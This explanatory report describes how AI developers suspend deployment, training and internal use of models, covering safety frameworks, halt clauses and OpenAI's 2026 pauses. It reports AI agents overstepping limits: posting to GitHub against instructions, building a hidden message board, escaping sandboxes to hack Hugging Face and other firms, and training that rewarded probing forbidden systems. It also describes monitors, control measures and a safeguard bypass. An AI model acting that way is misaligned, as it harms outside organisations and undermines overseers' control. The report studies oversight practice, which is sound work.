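# When AI Developers Suspend a Risky Deployment Practice

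## What counts as suspending a risky deployment practice?

Deployment means putting a trained AI model to work. A deployment practice is any of the ways that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do this. The most familiar is public release, where anyone with an account can use the model in an app or through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to the model. A company can also open a model to selected customers only. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two products that share one underlying model. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A safeguard is any measure meant to limit a risk, such as monitoring, isolation from the internet or a filter that blocks dangerous requests.

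A developer can also deploy a model internally, often before releasing it to the public. Even without customers, the model may be able to act on the outside world. During limited internal use, an OpenAI model built for very long tasks found a way to post on public repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub, although its instructions confined it to the workplace chat service Slack. NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* reports that OpenAI paused the internal deployment because of incidents like this one and later resumed it in a limited form.

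### When a test run is also a deployment

"Deployment" does not usually include training and testing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) treats deployment and development separately. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, which are those at or near the highest capability of their time. Its review covers the safety frameworks of twelve companies, which are published policies on which capabilities call for which safeguards and when the developer will halt deployment or development. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development.

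The separation suits pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a mass of data and takes no actions. It suits the later stages less well. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks, some of which require it to run code or install software. Developers put the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the code can touch, but a sandbox usually needs some opening. OpenAI writes in its technical account of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, that it let models install software through a package manager on its own network. In May and June it had begun RL training of several research models, none of them intended for public release, and one of these eventually drove the attack.

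A model with no planned customers broke into another company's systems, and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several more break-ins by AI models from 2026. Anthropic's staff reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Google's Gemini got into three companies during a test of its cyber abilities, once by guessing passwords and twice with credentials from a public repository. Meta's Muse hacked another company after a misconfigured test gave it internet access.

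Training and test runs with access to tools count as deployment practices because it made no difference to the affected companies that the run was labelled a test. OpenAI's own rules already partly covered this. As METR quotes them, a model that reaches a Critical capability threshold (a level of dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards) needs those safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI went further and wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capability. Pretraining doesn't count, because postponing it delays a future model but doesn't stop a working model from acting.

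### Six forms of stopping

News reports use "pause", "delay" and "halt" loosely, so comparing cases requires fixed terms. When OpenAI held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, Beaumont (2026) called this a delay in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, while KTVU wrote that OpenAI had halted the rollout.

An early attempt at sorting the options came from three researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, divided what a developer can do about a dangerous model already in use into five groups:

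- restrictions on users, such as blocking some accounts or serving only an approved list;
- limits on frequency, such as a cap on prompts per hour;
- restrictions on capabilities or features, such as filtering outputs or limiting how far a model can set its own sub-goals;
- restrictions on uses, such as a ban on high-stakes applications;
- shutdown, which ranges from removing the model from the market to cutting the power and destroying its files.

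Developers can combine these measures. For example, an outside auditor might keep the ability to fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular purpose) while everyone else loses it. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeats the list and treats it as a spectrum of measures that developers can combine.

The list starts once a model is in use, so it leaves out holding a model back before deployment. It also treats returning to an earlier model mainly as a fallback for customers. A coarser scale that includes both actions is easier to use for actual cases.

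| Form, from weakest to strongest | What the developer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | Keeps a new model from the public for now | OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 |
| Restricted access | Serves only users it has approved | Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected partners |
| Feature switched off | Removes one ability and leaves the rest running | Google stopped Gemini from making images of people in 2024 |
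| Rollback | Replaces a released model with an earlier version | OpenAI undid an update of GPT-4o in 2025 |
| Suspension | Stops a practice, or part of it, and means to resume | OpenAI paused internal use of its long-running model in 2026 |
| Withdrawal | Stops with no plan to resume | Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay in 2016 |

The ranking reflects how much use ends and whether the developer intends to resume it, not how disruptive the stop is. Rolling back a model that millions of people use can be more disruptive than withdrawing a day-old chatbot. The forms also overlap, since a company may suspend general access but keep serving users on an approved list. The difference between suspension and withdrawal depends on the developer's intention, which outsiders have to infer from what the company says. A suspension with no end date may become a withdrawal without an announcement.

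### The deployment-corrections cycle

O'Brien and colleagues focused less on the list of measures than on whether a company could carry one out in time. They borrowed a four-stage cycle from computer security, where the US standards institute NIST had long published a guide to handling incidents.

Before anything goes wrong, the company works out how its model could cause serious harm and sets triggers, meaning events or findings that start the decision to stop. It writes a response plan that names who decides, and agrees with customers on what they will use if it withdraws the model. One suggested trigger is evidence that somebody is using the model to design a new pathogen. The company would then hold an emergency meeting and decide to keep the model only for safety-critical customers, moving everybody else to the previous generation.

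Monitoring means watching for those triggers in logs, repeated tests, user reports and the press. Staff then sort the alerts into real incidents, known harmless activity and false alarms. The thresholds are hard to set because they must be high enough that people keep taking alerts seriously and the company doesn't pull the model unnecessarily, but low enough to catch the incidents that matter.

Execution has two parts. Containment limits the damage immediately, for instance by disabling an account. Remediation addresses the cause and may require changes to the model itself, which take time. Meanwhile, the company informs government agencies and customers and activates the fallbacks.

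During recovery, the company tests the repair, ideally with outsiders, decides whether to redeploy the model, and uses what it has learned in the next round of preparation. O'Brien and colleagues want "an extremely high bar" for redeploying a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe, and they acknowledge that in extreme cases there may be no recovery.

An invented case in their report combines the stages. At night, users of "Model D" start getting answers unrelated to their questions, because one copy of the model is hijacking requests to other copies to gain computing power. A person sees only about one in ten of these stray answers and can mark it as unsatisfactory, so the automatic limit of 3% unsatisfactory answers is reached only when about 30% of all answers are stray. The API then closes to all but a short list of essential users. By five in the morning, the security team has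 concluded that somebody has hacked the system. The chief executive is asleep, so the team lead consults the plan and shuts the model down without asking anyone.

OpenAI's staff faced a decision of this kind on 27 June 2026, after a monitoring tool alerted them to suspicious activity. They traced it to agents (models that act on their own over many steps) that were using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face followed in July. Monitoring had worked in the sense that staff received the alert and investigated it, and the practice continued because of their judgement. In their 2023 framework, O'Brien and colleagues advise companies to settle in advance who has the authority to stop, but they leave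 open who it should be. They do mention the Andon cord, which lets any worker on Toyota's production line halt the line.

They also wrote about models that customers use through an API, and expected problems to appear after release. The 2026 incidents began largely inside the companies or in their tests. The four stages apply there with little change, but the fallbacks for customers matter less.

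### Dependent customers and open weights

Customers are a large part of what makes a released model hard to withdraw. Microsoft pulled Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta pulled Galactica, a language model that made things up, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough to gain customers whose own products would break without it. They feared that companies would become less willing to pull a model once many other firms had built it into their software. A shutdown can break those applications and send their owners to a competitor, and in some industries it could lead to deaths. Contracts that guarantee a minimum uptime add to the pressure to keep a model running, so the researchers advise developers to write exceptions into them.

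Fable 5 provides a test of this, since it too had been out for only three days when Anthropic switched it off on 12 June 2026 after a US government order. Running sessions ended in an error and requests from customers' software failed, according to the Estonian outlet am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*. Anthropic advised those who had built on the model to move to others, and a British minister said the pause had affected customers in the United States and Britain. Suspending a model can therefore now cause disruption even three days after release. However, every other Claude model stayed available, which is the sort of fallback O'Brien and colleagues had in mind. Suspending a model that firms had relied on for a year would be a harder test.

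A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone with a copy can run the model on their own hardware. O'Brien and colleagues left openly published models out of their framework because restrictions on them are "largely unenforceable". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the same reason when the company delayed its open-weight model for more safety tests in July 2025: "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", as Silicon UK's *OpenAI Delays Open Source Model Indefinitely* quotes him. After the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 was released, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually taken down, but copies still circulate widely, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. With open weights, a developer can dependably stop deployment only before release.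 Theft of a closed model's weights would leave its developer in much the same position.

### Five facts to ask of any case

Two stops with the same name can have little in common. It helps to ask what triggered each one, who decided on it, what it covered, how long it lasted, and what had to be true before the practice could restart (the resumption condition).

The Fable 5 case is unusually well documented, mostly by Anthropic. The suspension was triggered by a report from researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around the model's safeguards that got it to identify software vulnerabilities, and by the export controls the US government applied when it learned of the report. The government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it went further than the order and cut off all users of both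 models. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, until 1 July, while some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 a little earlier. The formal condition for resuming access was that the government lift its controls. Before it did so, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which by its account blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

Anthropic also says that much weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, the trigger revealed little new danger, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in making that claim.

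The scope of a reported "pause" is easy to misread because the word can refer to several decisions. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* covers decisions that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described in November 2026. The company had suspended general release of new frontier models, delayed full internal deployment of one, and postponed pretraining of the next. It now required a 14-day wait before a new model could help build its successors. A developer can also resume work in stages. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI assessed individual workloads in August 2026 before letting them restart, and a significant number stayed paused until they had moved to more secure environments.

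Resumption conditions vary most in how easily an outsider could check them. Whether a government has lifted an order is a matter of record. Beaumont quotes OpenAI's statement that training of its most advanced models would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". That condition is harder for an outsider to check because the company that wants to resume also judges whether it may. Anthropic's promise to extend its pretraining delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January has the same weakness.

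Whether a developer stops is a separate question, and several factors may affect it. The company may have reached its aspiration level, the result that a decision-maker counts as success and compares actual results with. Its safeguards may have failed. The public may turn against the practice, investors may leave, or a government may order the company to stop. The company may have promised in writing to stop, or its employees may press it to stop or to continue. Rivals who carry on can make stopping look like a disadvantage. Organisations are also prone to escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a failing course of action because of what they have already put in.

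## What have developers promised to stop for?

Developers put their promises to stop in their safety frameworks. These halt clauses have four parts: a capability threshold, a test of whether a model has reached it, the safeguards that a model at that level needs, and a commitment to stop if those safeguards are not ready. The test matters because a developer that underestimates its model never checks whether the safeguards are ready. The early policies that METR compared therefore include evaluations meant to draw out a model's full abilities, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment.

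### OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI may not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A Critical model needs safeguards during development as well.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, explains that a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said on 7 August that its model Astra might meet this threshold, and judged on 1 September that it did. It tightened its rules before it was certain, requiring monitoring from 7 August whenever anyone ran Astra with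 tools, not only in training and tests.

The safeguards are mostly isolation and monitoring. OpenAI now separates risky workloads from the internet so that one compromised service should not give them a way out. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which should alert staff within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the workloads being monitored. Workloads that did not yet meet the new standard stayed paused. Astra could still be released after reaching the threshold, because the framework allows release with stronger safeguards.

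OpenAI's August rules also include a halt condition based on a model's behaviour rather than its capability. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are "expected to pause the activity". In June, before this rule, the staff on call investigated an alert and let the evaluation continue. The rule still relies on people to carry out the pause, and the 30 minutes start only once the monitoring has detected something.

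### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Other thresholds are much harder to test. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has one for models that automate AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold crossed if AI progress accelerated dramatically and automated research was the probable cause.

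"Dramatically" means double the rate of progress that Anthropic would otherwise expect, and double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models developed without much help from AI. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a year, so the effective scale of training grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, so the scale must grow 9 × 9 = 81-fold in a year.

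Anthropic clarified in July that AI tools would not meet the acceleration test if they only made up for a slowdown from other causes. The overall pace of progress would then stay level, even if it were far faster than it would be without the tools. Anthropic reasons that such a trend could well continue without accelerating. But a company could then automate much of its research and still not meet the test. In February, Anthropic (2026) had already written in its record of policy changes that ruling out its earlier research threshold for Claude Opus 4.6 was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

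### What stops, and who decides

Google DeepMind and Meta have similar frameworks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Before the company externally launches a model that has reached one of these levels, staff review a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett, Koessler and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough in the setting where people will use it. The 2025 version of the framework extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

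Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 is based on a list of disasters. Unless it can reduce the risk, Meta commits to stop developing a model that would uniquely enable one of them, and not to release a model that would bring one significantly closer. Later revisions may have changed the wording.

| Framework | What stops | Who decides | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Development and deployment, in two situations that depend on rivals | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases also the board and a trust | Public review of some risk reports |
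| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release at High; development too at Critical | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group; a board committee oversees | Published reports; outside evaluators from November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | External launch and some large internal deployments | Internal governance bodies | Outside experts may contribute |
| Meta, February 2025 | Release at high risk; development at critical risk | Senior managers | Outside experts may contribute |

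Anthropic has the most detailed rules for outside checks. It publishes a risk report on its models every three to six months. It must submit the report to an outside reviewer if it covers a model past the research threshold and Anthropic has removed information that matters for judging the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, can also ask for a review and must approve the reviewers. Reviewers cannot have any financial interest in the company. They receive an almost complete text and have 30 days to publish their comments.

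An outside reviewer's criticism can embarrass Anthropic but can't force it to stop. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and any plans that depend on it before the reviewer starts, so the comments may arrive after the decision. Another outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. Employees may be better placed to object, since at least 200 of them receive the complete report and staff can report violations anonymously.

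### From Seoul to version 3.0

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including these four, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below them. The text contains no exception for a company whose rivals go ahead with such models. But the commitments were voluntary, and each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had reached them. Governments could criticise a company that broke its word, but the commitments gave them no power to punish it.

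A developer can weaken a halt clause without changing the promise to halt. The change log of Anthropic's policy has an example for each of the other three parts. In October 2024 Anthropic changed a threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own, so that reaching it would lead to more tests instead of stricter safeguards. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequency before quality. In May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its ASL-3 security standard had to withstand. ASL-3 was the stricter of the two sets of safeguards it had defined in detail, and eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied them. Each change made it less likely that Anthropic would have to stop, though Anthropic gave reasons for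 each and some are persuasive. For example, it argued that few employees could steal a model and that misuse of dangerous biological knowledge was more likely to come from users who got around the filters.

In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that the overall risk does not increase, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported. OpenAI must also rigorously confirm that such a release has happened, announce the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI itself judges whether these conditions are met. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the update as bringing "stronger requirements" for reducing risk. That can be true even though OpenAI gained a way to lower its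 standard, because the standard also became more specific.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when a new version of its policy separated what it will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. The stricter safeguards are now largely recommendations. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this version the most significant update so far. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had opened with "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Under the original 2023 policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the consequence of lacking such safeguards was a temporary pause in training more powerful models.

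Anthropic's remaining commitment to delay applies in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a model past the research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards. Anthropic will then delay until its own safeguards match theirs.

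Anthropic has made no commitment to delay in the situation between these, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless. This is probably the most common case, since leading American developers are often only a few months apart, as Amodei pointed out in November 2026 according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. A revision in April made explicit that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but this does not commit the company to pausing, so nobody can hold it to doing so. Anthropic presented its pretraining delay in November as voluntary.

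Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that total risk depends on all developers, so if a careful one pauses while others continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. It also found lists of required controls too rigid for models whose abilities it can't yet describe. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals that it expects to be able to reach, and publicly grades itself on them. The board and the trust must approve any decision to proceed that rests largely on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

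Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who led much of the rewrite, defended it on the forum LessWrong in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He also thought that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. A commenter replied that if the commitment had been conditional all along, Anthropic could have written that into the policy, and called the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "of course massive". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many informed outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered every AI company's safety commitments worthless.

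The older text partly supports each side. A footnote did allow Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. But since version 3.0, Anthropic no longer has to stop when it is unsure about its rivals. Previously it had to stop unless it could point to a reckless rival, which is still roughly how OpenAI's exception works. Now it has to stop only if it has evidence that its rivals are far behind or well protected. Such evidence is hard to get, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know which situation applies.

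### Limits on risk and limits on capability

These exceptions for rivals depend on estimates of risk, although most thresholds describe capabilities. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed stating the acceptable risk directly. A developer might promise, for example, that its model will not raise the likelihood of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Such a limit is appealing because it concerns the harm itself. A capability matters only because of the harm it might lead to, and the same capability is more dangerous when a hundred million anonymous users have access to it than when ten vetted users do.

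A company could derive a capability threshold from a risk limit, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose the company accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model enables a mass-casualty attack, and expects 100 groups a year to try. If its filters stop 99 of them, the model can give the remaining group at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. If the filters stop only 90, the model can give each of the remaining ten only about a 1 in 100,000 chance, so the company would have to set its capability threshold ten times lower.

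Nobody knows how many groups will try, or how often filters will fail against determined attackers. Past attacks are too few to give a reliable rate. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They think regulators should eventually decide how much risk is acceptable. A company that sets its own limit has an interest in making it generous. It could also easily meet a limit based on uncertain estimates by adjusting the estimates, whereas an outsider can at least repeat a capability test.

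In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed an approach that relies even more heavily on capability. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and want companies to prove they have adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. They argue that people could lose control even of a fully aligned system, one that behaves as its developers intend, if it became too capable for humans to understand. They suggest basing the limits on perplexity, combined with other evaluations, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

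Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model assigns probability *pᵢ* to the *i*-th of *N* tokens in a text, its perplexity is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*). A value of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The measure is continuous and doesn't saturate as exam scores do, but it is only distantly related to any particular harm. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that values are hard to compare between companies and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published values, which come from its internal code, and that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

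### Safety cases before training

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dated back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It does not appear to have published a replacement by the beginning of December, but it has published rules and proposals that would change when it has to stop.

The most ambitious proposal concerns training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI's first guidelines for a safety case cover technical safeguards, how staff run the training, and the investigation of incidents in which a model acted against its developers' intentions.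 The halt clauses described so far let a developer continue until a test shows that a model has reached a threshold. Under this proposal, the developer would have to argue that the run is safe before continuing it, and would have to stop the run if the argument was inadequate.

Safety cases come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe them as defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. This description fits a training run poorly because the model changes during the run, so a case written at the start is partly about a model that does not exist yet. OpenAI accepts that it can't currently match aviation's rigour and calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". The proposal therefore leaves much room for documents that fall short of a real safety case.

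By 18 November 2026, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had introduced a safety-case process and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal deployment, and again before external deployment. It also considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. Its internal advisory group "may" review the company's decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI writes the safety case, assesses it and decides whether to proceed, so the strictness of the requirement depends on the company's own reviewers, whereas in aviation a regulator can refuse to accept the manufacturer's case.

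OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 with European and Californian law in mind, covers externally deployed models, but internally deployed ones only in some cases.

### The White House accord

Six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Its main contribution is outside scrutiny. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes it as a commitment to self-police. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

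OpenAI has since linked the accord to agreements it signed in November with four independent evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models while they train. Depending on the task, the evaluators can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished models, and can talk to the engineers responsible.

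This gives the evaluators far better access than readers of a published risk report have, and they could find out whether a safety case is sound while the run is still going. Their influence comes mainly from what they publish. OpenAI chose them and has not said they can halt a run, so if one of them found a serious flaw, OpenAI would still decide whether to stop.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) sets out principles for legislation that would go beyond the accord by covering internal use and requiring outside testing. According to Mathur's summary, companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and a regulator could block training, internal deployment or commercial release if it found the risks unacceptable.

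## Why did OpenAI suspend training and internal use of its models in 2026?

OpenAI suspended parts of its work several times in 2026, usually because its safeguards had failed. But similar failures earlier in the year had not led it to stop. In July it suspended work only after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In September it halted training of its most capable models after one agent sent about twenty trivial questions to a public chatbot.

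Most of the stops followed incidents like these. The August stop was also partly because OpenAI thought its upcoming model, Astra, might prove Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it failed a safety test.

| Stop | Trigger | What it covered | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-running model, before July | Misbehaviour during internal use | Internal use of one model | Unpublished; limited access returned several weeks before 20 July |
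| Halt after the Hugging Face attack, July | Agents broke into another company | Research runs that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access | Short for some work; much Astra and cyber work still paused on 18 August |
| RL pause, announced 18 August | The attack, and the forecast about Astra | RL training of the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| Largest planned RL run | The same, plus doubts about alignment | One run | Until 28 August |
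| September pause | An agent in training reached the internet | Training, testing and internal use, with tools, of the most capable models | Until 1 October; 11 days by OpenAI's count |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Failed internal safety test | Public release | OpenAI dropped the planned October date |

### The long-running model

The first suspension involved a model that could work on one problem for very long periods. Around May, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim in geometry. Some staff were using the model under monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, explains that earlier models usually gave up and returned to the user when they met a restriction. This one often kept trying. For example, it posted its results on GitHub. On another task, it found that other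 systems had privately submitted successful solutions, and it tried to obtain them.

OpenAI's tests before internal deployment had missed this behaviour, so the company paused access. It then turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions during long sessions. It also built a monitor that tracks the whole session, because each step can look acceptable even when the full sequence isn't. The monitor can pause a session and prompt the user to review it.

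Before restoring access, staff replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged that all the ones they missed were low severity. One of these was a command that would have ended every process the model could end on its machine if it hadn't timed out. Someone outside the company might have rated that differently. OpenAI gave no figure for the cost of the pause, but it was probably small because few people were using the model and none were customers.

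The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for taking the model offline and publishing a candid account. He wrote in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* that the problems were severe enough that the company was "forced" to take the model offline. This pause is the clearest case in 2026 of OpenAI noticing a failure of its safeguards, stopping, making repairs and testing them before it resumed. The only known harm to outsiders before the pause was an unwanted post on a public site. However, OpenAI applied the lesson mainly to this one model. It was training other research models at the same time and testing them with fewer safeguards.

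### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI had several chances to stop those models before they attacked anyone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. In June, the staff on call looked into an alert and let the evaluation continue.

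On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded an internal service until it failed. The security team opened an incident the next day, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. The cybersecurity evaluations, which had stopped, then restarted. Staff treated the problem as a service fault. The people in charge of the response did not know about the message board or how much the agents were communicating. Rebuilding the service happened to delete the board, and by 8 July the agents had made another.

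They broke into Hugging Face's systems over the following days. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Three days later, an OpenAI security alert flagged unusual activity and staff began stopping the evaluation. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, nearly eight weeks after the first warnings.

OpenAI then suspended all work on its research clusters that involved frontier models running code or using tools that might reach the internet. It also quarantined the weights of the model that had led the attack. OpenAI says it restored a more limited way of running code "fairly quickly". It then decided separately whether each remaining workload could resume, requiring stronger isolation from the internet and from other systems. Safety and alignment work had priority in moving to the new environments. OpenAI says these measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier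 research" but has not quantified either.

OpenAI already had stronger safeguards than the ones that failed. To measure what its models could do, it had tested them without the protections included in customers' versions. It had also excluded these tests from its monitoring of chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from the attack. If the estimate is right, part of the fix was to extend existing protection to more of the company's work, which would help explain why some of that work could resume so soon.

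OpenAI had a reason to hold back training as well as the evaluations, because training was harder to repair. The agents had been trying to pass ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved correctly. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI found that the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. During a training run that contributed to the main model, probing of forbidden parts of the system had become more common, and the training had rewarded some of it. Better isolation would make this probing less dangerous, but the model would still be inclined to do it.

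### Three reasons for the August pause

Astra had not taken part in the attack. OpenAI's warning on 7 August that the model might be Critical was a forecast. The office of US Rep. Ted Lieu quotes the company as saying that its preliminary tests were "strong enough" to leave the possibility open. OpenAI slowed Astra's development while it continued testing. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay, which suggests that the government had not ordered it.

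The forecast was correct. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. In expert-led assessments, it also found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system. According to OpenAI, these results led to the formal rating of 1 September.

OpenAI's safety framework appears to have influenced the decision to slow Astra down. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical threshold to work out further protections. OpenAI went further than it had promised by acting before it was sure Astra had reached that threshold. But many of the same workloads had already stopped because of the Hugging Face attack, so it is hard to tell whether the promise alone would have led to the slowdown.

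On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned RL run was still on hold. It gave several explanations. In the announcement, it cited both the attack and the forecast about Astra. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune. Two weeks later, in its account of Astra's safeguards, it described the two-week pause as a way to harden its training systems after the attack.

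Altman gave a third reason, telling the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI was slowing training because its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Mowshowitz, who quotes the interview, thinks this was perhaps the main reason.

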